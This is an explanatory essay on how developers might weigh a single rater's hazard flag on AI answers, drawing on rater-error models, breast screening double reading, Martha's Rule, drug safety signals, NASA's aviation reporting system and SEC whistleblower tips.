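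A panel of ten is far too small for the proof to apply. Suppose the nine raters who called the answer harmless each predict that 5% of people will call it harmful. The actual share is 10%, so "harmful" wins as long as the tenth rater predicts less than 55%. A specialist who expects to be alone would win, but so might someone who pressed the wrong key. If the nine had each predicted 12%, "harmless" would win whatever the tenth predicted. Predictions are still worth collecting, because a comment like "most people won't recognise this" gives a reviewer something to check.

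### Test items with known answers

A past record is only useful if it includes enough hazards. If one answer in 1,000 is hazardous, a rater who labels 1,000 answers will see about one hazard. Even if we knew that answer was hazardous, under the default settings in Pullin and colleagues' software, catching it would raise the rater's estimated detection rate from 60% to 64%, and missing it would lower the estimate to 53%.

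Seeded test items, which have known labels, solve this. If the same rater catches 36 of 40 seeded hazards, the estimate rises to 85%. Dawid and Skene treated known answers as a separate, simpler case, in which the error table comes from direct counts rather than agreement with other raters.

Harmless test items matter just as much, and a developer needs many more of them. If a rater flags none of 300 harmless items, the developer can rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or higher with about 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 items with no false alarms. Some of these items should look alarming, since a rater who never flags a cake recipe may still flag every mention of a toxic chemical.

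Known answers can also guide the alternating method. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels as the starting point for a Dawid-Skene analysis of two language models' classifications. A developer could also hold the known labels fixed in every round so that the majority can't overrule them.

Even this would not keep the specialist's flags in the earlier example from being discarded if the developer used one error table for all hazards. Suppose the developer seeds 20 obscure hazards, and the specialist catches all of them while the other nine raters catch none. Across these and the 100 obvious hazards, each of the nine would have a detection rate of 83%. The model would then put the chance of all nine missing a hazard at about one in ten million, and would still treat the specialist's flags as errors. With a separate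 table for obscure chemical hazards, the model would give almost no weight to the nine raters' silence and nearly full weight to the specialist's flag.

The known labels have to come from outside the panel, for example from laboratory tests, specialist review or confirmed incidents. If they came from earlier majority votes, the test would again measure agreement. Even with outside labels, a chemist's good score on known chemical hazards is strong evidence about their judgment of familiar hazards but much weaker evidence about their flag for something new.

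## What happens when one person can trigger a second review?

If a rater's record isn't enough to tell whether a new flag is right, the developer can ask someone else to review the case. Breast screening programmes do this routinely. Doctors also follow the women afterwards, so we can count how many of the flags raised by only one reader were correct and work out what would have happened under other rules.

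### Two readers and a discussion

BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give a 1, the result is negative. If either gives a 2 or higher, the case goes to a consensus review, where radiologists discuss the images and either recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the finding. A third radiologist joins if two can't agree.

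In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) studied 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017, with two years of follow-up. The programme found 3,024 cancers at screening, and in 697 of them (23%) one of the two readers had scored the mammogram as normal.

Most lone flags were still false alarms. The programme found cancer in 1.9% of the 35,818 women flagged by only one reader, compared with 16.4% of the 14,204 flagged by both.

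These counts also give rough likelihood ratios. If we assume that all interval cancers (those diagnosed between one screening and the next) were already present at the first screening, one flag multiplied the odds of cancer by about three and two flags by about 24. Two normal scores divided the odds by about five.

When only one reader in Norway flags a case, the disagreement is usually milder than a 10 against nine scores of 1 or 2. A score of 2, which means "probably benign", is enough to start a discussion. Martiniussen and colleagues grouped all scores of 2 and above, so their results don't show how often a reader who gives a 5 is right when the other gives a 1.

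### Three rules for the same mammograms

The next table compares the consensus rule with two simpler ones, assuming that the readers would have given the same scores under each.

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if both readers flag | 14,204 (2.9%) | At least 2,327 | At least 16.4 |
| Hold a consensus review after any flag (actual rule) | 19,780 (4.1%) | 3,024 | 15.3 |
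| Recall on any flag | 50,022 (10.3%) | At least 3,024 | At least 6.0 |

Two rows are marked "at least" because their rules would have recalled some women whom the consensus review dismissed, and a few of those women later turned out to have cancer.

Requiring both readers to agree would have missed the 697 cancers that only one of them saw. Compared with that rule, the consensus review found one more cancer for every eight or nine extra recalls. Recalling every flagged woman would have added 30,242 recalls. Doctors diagnosed 394 cancers in those women by the end of the next screening round, so even if the extra recalls had found them all, they would have found only one cancer for every 77 women recalled.

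The consensus review did well because it was selective about cases that only one reader had flagged. It dismissed 75% of them, compared with 23% of the cases that both readers had flagged. Among the single-flag cases it recalled, 7.9% had cancer, about four times the share among all single-flag cases. The review also added relatively little work, with about one discussion for every 20 initial readings.

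### Readers adjust to the rule

The 10.3% in the table is probably too high, because radiologists would score differently if every score of 2 sent a woman to hospital. A region in the south of the Netherlands recalls women on either reader's decision, without any discussion. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 mammograms from that region, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's opinion. Together they recalled only 3.6% of the women, a smaller share than the Norwegian programme recalled with its consensus review.

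A Dutch reader who flags a mammogram is deciding to recall the woman, whereas a Norwegian reader can give a score of 2 and leave that decision to the discussion. This plausibly explains why Dutch readers flag mammograms less often, although the two programmes also differ in other ways, including the ages of the women they screen.

The first Dutch reader alone would have recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second reader added 612 recalls and 82 cancers, so 13.4% of the extra recalls found cancer, compared with 21.0% of the first reader's. Of the 612 women, 422 needed only more imaging to settle the question, not a biopsy. Following up a flag from a single reader is less of a burden when the next test is less invasive.

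Coolen and colleagues caution that a radiologist might read differently without a second reader as backup. If so, the 616 cancers the first reader found aren't a reliable guide to what one radiologist working alone would find.

Small British studies suggest that the value of a second review depends on how and where a clinic uses it. In one of the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Christine Robinson and Norlinda Johnston describe 815 women in Northern Ireland whose two readers had disagreed. Consensus meetings recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers, or 4.9% of the disagreements. This is more than twice the Norwegian figure, perhaps because readers in Northern Ireland need stronger suspicion before they flag a case.

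Another abstract describes a screening unit in Gateshead that began sending mammograms to a third reader even when both of the first two wanted a recall. Its recall rate for women attending for the first time fell from 7.1% to 4.6%, and it did not find fewer cancers. But the national target for recalls had also changed, so the unit couldn't tell how much the third reader contributed. Double reading helped much less at a Tayside clinic for women who already had symptoms, where it found seven additional cancers in about 8,400 mammograms.

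### What the consensus review missed

Women whom the Norwegian consensus review dismissed were more likely to be diagnosed with cancer later than women whom nobody had flagged. Doctors diagnosed an interval cancer in 0.39% of the dismissed women, compared with 0.17% of women with two normal scores. After Martiniussen and colleagues adjusted for age and for whether it was a woman's first screening, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high. The odds of a cancer at the next screening were 2.8 times as high.

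Women whom the programme recalled, tested and cleared also had more interval cancers later, so these figures can't simply be read as the reviewers' error rate. The published odds ratio for the recalled women is 1.8, but it appears to include women whose cancer was found at recall as if they could still get an interval cancer. Excluding them gives an unadjusted ratio of about 2.1, close to the unadjusted 2.3 for the dismissed women.

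A flag therefore seems to pick out women at higher risk, or breasts that are hard to read, as well as particular tumours. An earlier Norwegian review supports this. Among interval cancers in women who had been through a false alarm, fewer than half (42.9%) were at the spot that had prompted the recall. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest offering women whose flags were dismissed another mammogram after one year instead of two, which would use the information in the flag without recalling everyone immediately.

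Of the 911 interval cancers in the study, 735 (81%) were in women whom neither reader had flagged, so their cases never went to consensus review.

A rule that lets one person trigger a review can't help with a hazard that everyone misses. If the two readers had missed cancers independently, their rates of agreement imply that they would have missed no more than about 52 of the same cancers. Many of the 735 interval cancers were probably too small to see at the time or had not started growing. But Martiniussen and colleagues cite research in which 20–25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier images once reviewers knew about the diagnosis. That would be roughly 150 to 180 of the 735, about three times as many as independent errors would produce.

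### Cancers that might never have caused harm

Counting every extra cancer found as a success overstates the benefit of lone flags. Some small, slow-growing cancers would never have troubled the woman, and finding them exposes her to unnecessary treatment. Coolen and colleagues raise this possibility for the cancers that only their second reader found, most of which were small or had not spread beyond the milk ducts.

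The Norwegian cancers that only one reader flagged were also milder on average. Their median size was 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those that both readers flagged, and 25% were still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 16%. Among invasive cancers with a recorded grade, 13% of those that only one reader flagged were in the most aggressive grade, compared with 24% of those that both flagged.

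That still leaves 67 aggressive cancers that one of the two readers had scored as normal. A hospital in Swindon reviewed 132 cancers that only one reader had caught, and its results were less reassuring, with 28% of the invasive cancers in the most aggressive grade. Nobody can say how many of the 697 Norwegian women benefited from the lone flag without an untreated comparison group, though the number was probably well above zero and well below 697.

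### Martha's Rule

In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis in an English hospital after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. Her family had raised concerns that she was getting worse, but staff did not respond. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports that a coroner ruled she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

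Martha's Rule, which English hospitals began to introduce in 2024, lets a single patient, relative or staff member call for a rapid second opinion if they think a patient is deteriorating and the team in charge isn't responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. Reviewers judged that 4,336 of them (32%) concerned acute deterioration, a rapid worsening of the patient's health. The share was 60% for calls from staff, 29% for calls from families and 20% for calls from patients.

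Staff have clinical training and probably know better what the line is for. But relatives made so many more calls that they accounted for 2,814 of the 4,336 deterioration calls, and staff for 1,153. A hospital that listened only to staff, the most precise callers, would have missed nearly three-quarters of the correct warnings.

Precision also depends on what one counts as a correct call:

| A call is correct if it led to or concerned | Calls | Share of all calls |
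|---|---|---|
| A transfer of care after deterioration | 574 | 4% |
| A transfer or another change in treatment after deterioration | 2,504 | 19% |
| Acute deterioration | 4,336 | 32% |
| Acute deterioration or another clinical concern | 7,676 | 57% |

The other clinical concerns include delayed tests and problems with medication. A further 3,360 calls were about poor communication or discharge plans, which are real problems even if they aren't emergencies. The 574 "transfer of care" cases include 203 referrals or moves to specialists, and only 200 are recorded as moves to intensive care or a high-dependency unit. NHS England's description of an earlier total of 524 transfers as "potentially life-saving interventions" may therefore be generous.

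### Did the callers know something the monitors missed?

Hospitals already use an early warning score to spot deterioration. Nurses calculate it from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high enough score triggers a review. From June 2025, hospitals recorded whether the score would have triggered a review. Among 2,255 deterioration calls with a score taken beforehand, it would not have done so in 1,816 (81%). Of those 1,816 calls, 1,248 led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

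This is encouraging evidence that callers notice things the measurements leave out. A parent knows how a child normally talks and behaves, and a score built from heart rate and temperature doesn't include that knowledge. In the other 439 cases, someone called even though the score was already high enough to trigger a review. Some of these callers may have been impatient, but others may have found that nobody was acting on the score.

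But the figures can't show how many patients would have come to harm without the call. A nurse might have noticed the same change an hour later, or the next score might have been higher. The data also leave out patients the score identified but nobody called about, so they don't show which method catches more. NHS England urges caution and says it did not publish the data for comparing escalation tools.

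The programme as a whole has no comparison group either. Hospitals did not randomly assign the phone line to some wards, and nobody reviewed a random sample of patients without a call. The outcomes are also clinicians' decisions, so a change in treatment shows that the reviewer took the concern seriously but does not show that the patient would otherwise have got worse.

### Who calls, and how often

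People choose whether to call, so callers may not represent all patients. In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. An independent evaluation at three hospitals found that isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and people who have trouble with the language faced barriers to using the line, though they may need it most. Yet patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of deterioration calls and 21.3% of hospital care episodes, so low awareness doesn't necessarily mean low use. The hospitals that joined first may also serve a different population from the rest.

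The share of calls about deterioration fell from 46% (up to May 2025) to 26% (June 2025 to March 2026). Publicity may have brought in more calls about other matters. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care nurse describes a local service that used to receive five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with genuine worries about a patient. As Martha's Rule became better known, the nurse says, more people called about complaints and waiting times. This is one person's account, but advertising a phone line would predictably have this effect.

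Paperwork may explain more of the fall. NHS England changed the list of outcomes that hospitals could record in June 2025. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) counted 2,277 deterioration calls by the end of July. Setting that beside the later report leaves only about 330 for June and July together, or 23% of the calls in those months. Such an abrupt drop looks more like a change in classification than a gradual change in who was calling. (NHS England advises against comparing its reports, and hospitals sometimes revise their figures, so this is only a rough check.)

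The number of calls is still manageable on average. In March 2026 there were 1,180, or about five or six per hospital site, in a country with around 1.5 million hospital admissions a month. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the monthly total reached a record 1,678 in July 2026, by which time the programme had received more than 19,000 calls. Emergency departments in seven hospital trusts tried the rule for several months, received 69 calls and needed no extra clinical staff. The health service plans to extend the rule to all emergency departments by March 2028.

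But some nights can be much busier than the average. The critical care staff who look after the sickest patients often answer the calls too, so a complaint about waiting times takes them away from those patients. A three-year national evaluation that began in July 2026 should show more clearly how well the rule works.

### When nobody learns the answer

The most useful part of the Norwegian evidence for AI ratings is that biopsies and two years of follow-up showed which flags were right. AI developers usually can't reproduce that check. They often know only whether a reviewer agreed with the flag, because a user who follows dangerous advice rarely reports back.

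In Norway, reviewers' agreement would have been a poor substitute for a diagnosis in judging whether a lone flag was right. The consensus review upheld 25% of lone flags by recalling the woman, but only 1.9% of all lone flags led to a cancer diagnosis. A recall only means that a finding deserves more tests, so this gap isn't a failure of the review. But treating the reviewers' decisions as the truth would have made lone flags seem about 13 times as precise as they were. It would also have meant counting all 27,008 dismissed lone flags as false alarms, although 340 of the women flagged had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening round.

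In that respect, AI ratings are more like Martha's Rule. The 32% figure for hospital calls, like the adjudicator's verdicts in *DisaBench*, depends on the reviewer's judgment.

The screening percentages don't transfer directly to AI ratings. Norwegian screening uses two readers rather than ten, and they are specialists who typically read about 3,000 mammograms a year. The average reader flagged 6.6% of women. If ten raters each independently flagged that share of AI answers, about half of all answers would have at least one flag, so sending each of them to a second review would not be very selective.

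A false alarm about an AI answer takes some reviewer time and may delay a release, while a false alarm in breast cancer screening can mean weeks of fear and a needle biopsy. One real hazard for every 77 extra reviews might be too few to justify the reviews in a screening programme, but more than enough for a developer looking for catastrophic answers. The developer would have to make sure that the hazards were real, since an answer can break a written rule without being likely to hurt anyone, just as a slow-growing cancer can meet the definition of cancer and never cause illness.

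The difference in follow-up matters most for dismissed flags. Norway's screening programme invites women back after two years whatever the reviewers decided, so routine screening reveals some of the reviewers' mistakes. An AI answer that a reviewer has cleared isn't checked again unless the developer keeps it and retests it.

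## How do drug and aviation safety systems treat rare reports?

Drug regulators keep reports that they can't confirm. If a doctor suspects that a new medicine damaged a patient's liver, that report alone can rarely show that the medicine was the cause, because liver damage has other causes too. But the report stays in a database, and regulators consider it again when another doctor reports the same thing.

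The EU's database, EudraVigilance, holds nearly 17.9 million cases of suspected side effects. It received about 1.77 million reports on medicines in general use during 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Drug companies forwarded most of them, and about 6% originally came from European patients and consumers. No agency could study each report closely, so regulators first use statistics to pick out groups of reports worth reading.

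### From single reports to a signal

Disproportionality analysis checks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. Suppose a database contains a million reports, and 2,000 of them concern drug X:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 6 | b = 1,994 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 997,000 |

A common measure, which Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, define along with several others, is the reporting odds ratio:

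ROR = (a / c) / (b / d) = ad / bc

Here it is 3.0, so the odds that a report mentions liver failure are three times as high for drug X as for other drugs. Six reports could be a coincidence, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval:

e^(ln ROR ± 1.96 √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

For drug X, this runs from 1.3 to 6.7. Analysts usually call a drug and reaction a "signal of disproportionate reporting" if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least three reports (some require five), so drug X qualifies.

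The ratio does not measure risk, because the database doesn't record how many people took the drug. It can also change for reasons unrelated to the reaction. If news coverage of a harmless rash brought in another 2,000 reports about drug X, the ratio for liver failure would fall to 1.5 and the lower end of the interval to 0.7, so the signal would disappear even though the drug would be no safer for the liver.

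Reviewers therefore read the reports behind a statistical signal. They check whether the product information already lists the reaction, whether the reports contain enough detail, and whether something other than the drug could explain the reaction. If these checks support the signal, the EU's safety committee assesses it. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* lists the committee's options, which include doing nothing, requesting a study from the manufacturer, changing the warnings and urgently restricting the drug's use.

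### Why regulators usually want three reports

Suppose another reaction is so rare that only ten reports about other drugs mention it, and one report about drug X does. The reporting odds ratio is about 50, and the lower end of its interval is 6.4. That is high enough to flag the reaction, but it isn't flagged because the minimum is three reports.

If drug X had nothing to do with the reaction, we would expect 0.022 reports of the reaction among the drug's 2,000 reports. The chance of at least one would be about 2%, and of three or more about one in 570,000. Regulators compare thousands of drugs with thousands of reactions, so they would find many single reports like this by chance, but far fewer groups of three.

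That calculation assumes the three reports are independent. A doctor, a manufacturer and a medical journal may all describe the same patient, in which case the three reports should count as one. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency assessed about 203,000 pairs of possible duplicates in its database.

Raising the minimum number of reports needed for a signal reduces false signals but also loses real ones. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* (Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues, 2014) tested this with two drugs for prostate disease and two for diabetes. Raising the minimum from three reports to five cut statistical signals by 14–36%, but it also removed 33–70% of the signals that experts had classed as possible new reactions.

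Comparing each drug only with others for the same condition worked better. Many false signals come from the disease itself, as when a complication of diabetes looks like a reaction to a diabetes drug. Grundmark and colleagues removed up to 63% of these false signals with this comparison, and in most cases the number of possible new reactions stayed the same or rose. They tested only four drugs, but the result suggests looking for the source of false alarms before requiring more people to report the same reaction.

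### Events that regulators review without waiting

The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of designated medical events, which are "inherently serious and often medicine-related". Its reviewers look at reports of these events "irrespective of statistical criteria". The 2020 version of the list contained 62 terms. One example of such an event is torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance that certain drugs can cause.

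We can think of the list as a threshold that falls as severity rises. If a review costs *c* and catching a real hazard prevents harm worth *H*, a review is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the hazard is real satisfies

p > c / H

If the harm outweighs the effort of a review by 50 to 1, the regulator should review any report with more than a 2% chance of reflecting a real harm. At 5,000 to 1, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and one report may be enough to justify a review. A developer could set thresholds for AI oversight data in a similar way.

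Severity is only part of the reason for the list. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) mainly argues that medicines cause most cases of some events, so even the first report is fairly likely to be right. The agency then adds other events that are too serious to miss. It notes that a reaction's seriousness has no obvious bearing on whether the drug caused it, and warns that prioritizing every report of a death could produce many false signals. People who take medicines are often ill, and some die of their illness.

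The list may have had little effect in practice. Researchers classified 4,520 signals, published around the world between 1986 and 2020, by whether they concerned a listed event. Signals about listed events rested on a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for other signals. If one report were often enough for a listed event, many of those signals should have rested on only one or two. A randomly chosen signal about a listed event had fewer reports than a randomly chosen other signal about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In both groups, the median time from first report to published signal was about nine years.

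This is weak evidence against the list. Many of the signals are older than the 2017 guideline, and many came from people outside the European system. The researchers also counted reports in a worldwide database, which may have included reports that the people who raised the signal hadn't seen. Still, the nine-year delay shows that labelling an event as important doesn't guarantee a quick response.

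Report quality made a larger difference. When reports were well documented, with details such as the dose, the patient's age and the time before symptoms began, the median delay was only two or three years. Strong cases may attract both careful reporting and quick action, so better forms alone might not shorten the delay by seven years. But the finding is a good reason to ask a rater who gives a lone 10 to explain it.

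### What became of 1,201 potential signals

In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. About 68% came from screening the database, 27% from scientific literature and 4% from other regulators.

| Result by the end of 2025 | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74.4% |
| Review still under way | 175 | 14.6% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
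| Assessed by the safety committee | 33 | 2.7% |

The 2.7% is not the precision of the reports. Each potential signal concerns a drug and a reaction, and is often based on several reports. Reviewers may close a signal because the reaction is already known. Validation means only that a signal deserves further investigation.

National regulators sent the committee another 27 signals, making 60 in all. The committee recommended changing the product information for 26 of them and considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12. One, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the vaccine. The other 21 were still being assessed at the end of the year. Of the 39 with a result, 27 (69%) led to a recommendation to change the product information or to a formal review.

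That is a high success rate, but the committee sees only the signals that earlier reviewers have let through. New product information also doesn't prove that the drug causes the reaction, since Cutroneo and colleagues point out that reactions are sometimes listed as a precaution, without real evidence of a causal link. The changes also vary greatly in importance. One of the 26 concerned eyelash growth in people taking the cancer drug afatinib.

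Under a pilot scheme that began in 2018, manufacturers had sent regulators 61 separate notifications by the end of 2025. Regulators considered 13 of these valid, and only one reached the committee as a confirmed signal. The EU has now ended the scheme.

### What drug withdrawals can and can't prove

The best argument for taking individual reports seriously comes from drugs that regulators or manufacturers later withdrew. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined the evidence available before each withdrawal between 1953 and 2013. For 330 of the 462 drugs (71%), the strongest evidence was case reports, which describe what happened to individual patients. (The category also includes some weaker kinds of comparative study.)

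This share has fallen over time, from 85% for withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s. It was 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although that is only nine drugs out of 26.

Regulators can act on case reports when no better evidence exists, but withdrawing a drug doesn't show that the reports were right. A regulator may withdraw a drug as a precaution, particularly if patients have a safer alternative. Once the drug is gone, researchers have less reason to find out whether it caused the harm, and fewer patients to study. Citing the withdrawal as proof of the reports would be circular, because the reports led to it.

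Regulators in different countries also reached different decisions. Onakpoya and colleagues found that 179 of the drugs (39%) were withdrawn in only one country and 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide. Some of the drugs not withdrawn worldwide may never have been sold elsewhere, but the pattern still suggests that some withdrawals did not follow conclusive evidence.

The 71% figure measures how often case reports preceded a drug's withdrawal. Even if every withdrawn drug had been dangerous, it would not show how often case reports are right, because it leaves out the reports that led to nothing.

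Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, found 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs in published disproportionality analyses and searched for later studies that tested them. None had received a detailed confirmatory study by June 2023. A later cohort study was relevant to one, a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage, and found no association between the drugs and poor birth outcomes.

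These signals came from journal analyses, so they don't show how often regulators investigate the signals they find themselves. Some follow-up studies may also have been unfinished or unpublished. But some of the signals are probably false alarms, because anyone can download a public database and quickly test hundreds of combinations. If a researcher tested 1,000 drug–reaction pairs with no real connection, without applying the minimum number of reports, about 25 would have intervals entirely above 1 by chance.

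Loke and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier work on 63 published case reports. Almost six years after publication, 52 of them still had no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies had supported three. The share of correct reports could be as low as 5% or much higher, because most were never properly tested.

Other researchers have compared reporting ratios with better evidence and found mixed results. Loke and colleagues describe a study of 125 adverse effects of six drugs in which the ratios were only weakly related to results from systematic reviews. Another study found a significant correlation for 15 drug–reaction pairs, but the researchers had chosen pairs for which regulators already had good evidence of harm. Its results show that reporting ratios can reflect known dangers, but they don't show that a new high ratio is likely to indicate a real danger.

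### A near miss that other pilots never heard about

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

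The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, responded by funding a reporting system and asking NASA to run it. NASA does not investigate or punish pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting their mistakes to it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has since received more than 2.3 million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

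People who report a violation also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that it will not fine them or suspend their certificate if:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years; and
- they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

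Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they can phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, removes identifying details from its records and destroys the original report. Reports of accidents or crimes do not get the same protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities.

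Confidentiality encourages people to report, but it also prevents NASA from keeping personal records that could distinguish careful reporters from careless ones, so analysts have to judge each report by its contents. Even with confidentiality, an employer accused in a report may be able to guess who sent it.

If a report describes a possible hazard, the analysts can alert whoever has the power to fix it. They send an alert bulletin for urgent problems and a "For Your Information" notice for less urgent ones. NASA can't order anyone to act on these alerts. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts.

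Some alerts are easy to check. One concerned a holding pattern, the path aircraft fly while waiting, near a navigation beacon. The FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions and arranged a correction. Another concerned pavement markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that they met the standards but agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that could be hard to see in bad weather. After a third, about procedures at Charlotte airport, the airport found that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions.

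A single report can be enough in cases like these because someone can inspect the chart or the pavement. A single case of liver failure is harder to interpret, since the patient might have become ill without the drug. Many flags on AI answers are more like the chart error. If a rater says an answer contains a step toward a weapon, a chemist can check the answer without waiting for two more raters to notice the step.

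### Why reports don't show how common a hazard is

NASA does not verify reports before adding them to its public database (*ASRS Database Online*). The FAA adds that reporters can misjudge what happened to them. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurement. A report can therefore misstate the severity of an event that did happen.

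More accurate reports would still not reveal how common a hazard is, because the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = events × the share of events that people report

Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors and report half of them because they want immunity. They also come across 10,000 confusing signs but report only 2%, because a confusing sign doesn't put their licence at risk. NASA would receive 500 reports about altitude and 200 about signs, although the signs caused trouble ten times as often.

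The public database is a further selection, containing fewer than 20% of submitted reports according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The FAA therefore advises against using the system to determine trends or how incidents are distributed, but considers it potentially very effective for identifying hazards that need further analysis.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded many flights. We can't infer from this drop whether individual flights became safer.

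NASA also tried to measure rates by surveying pilots about a recent period, commonly the previous 60 days. But some pilots said they had flown 400 to 600 hours in that time, far more than the rules for airline pilots allow. Outside experts advised against using the public data to estimate rates. Surveying a known number of people fixes the problem of who chooses to report, but they can still give false answers about rare events.

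An AI developer can avoid both problems more easily by having specialists examine every answer in a random sample. If the specialists reliably recognise the hazard, the share of sampled answers that contain it is a fair estimate of how common it is, whereas even a large count of raters' flags is not.

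## How often do whistleblowers and formal dissenters turn out to be right?

The warnings people remember are an even more selective sample than the reports pilots send to NASA. Roger Boisjoly's is probably the best known. In July 1985, as an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, he warned in a memo that rubber seals in the boosters could fail and kill a crew. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning, he and his colleagues told NASA that cold would stiffen the seals. The company advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

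Other Thiokol engineers also opposed the launch, and managers overruled them, so Boisjoly was not really a lone flag. The evidence also looked less clear that night than it does now. Engineers had found the worst leakage of hot gas past the seals after the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, but also some after a launch at 75°F.

To know how often such warnings are right, we would need a list of every objection engineers raised before every launch. Most people have forgotten the objections that came before a safe flight. Other objections led to a repair or a delay, and nobody can tell whether they prevented an accident. In the famous cases, the dissenter was right and the managers went ahead anyway.

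Even a complete list of warnings would be hard to score. Suppose an engineer correctly judges that a shuttle launch has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. Four times out of five, the shuttle will return safely and the warning will look like a false alarm.

Reporting channels that record every report they receive avoid part of this problem, because their records include warnings that were not borne out. Most of these reports concern past events, such as theft or fraud. Investigators can check an accusation of theft much more easily than a prediction that a seal will fail, so the figures are a better guide to how often accusations are right than to how often forecasts are.

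### Tips to the US financial regulator

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays people whose information leads to a successful case. It received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) noted that the same two people had also submitted tips in the previous two years.

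| Fiscal year | All tips | From two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The total number of tips rose by 36% in 2024, although everyone else sent slightly fewer than the year before. In 2025 the total rose by only 8%, while everyone else sent over a third more tips than in 2024. A developer that counts flags instead of the people who raise them could misread its data in the same way.

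Few tips earn money. The SEC made awards to 48 people in 2025, worth more than $60 million. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026. Dividing the 48 awards by the 15,000 tips from everyone else gives 0.3%, but this low rate doesn't show that nearly all tips are worthless.

But a true tip can earn no award. To qualify, a person must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, so a truthful report of a small fraud, or of a large one the SEC never pursues, earns nothing. An accurate tip may also add nothing if investigators already have the information from another source. People must apply within 90 days of the SEC's notice that a case qualifies, and awards often relate to tips from earlier years.

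The number of cases also limits how many tips can earn awards, so the share that do would be tiny even if every tip were true. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026. The 48 awards in 2025 came from 31 cases, or about 1.5 people per case. If all 348 actions had produced awards at that rate, about 540 people would have received one, which is equal to less than 4% of the 15,000 tips.

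Refusals are just as hard to interpret. In 2025 the SEC turned down 275 people who claimed credit for cases it had won. Some of their tips had nothing to do with the case. Others may have been correct but late, or may never have reached the staff working on it.

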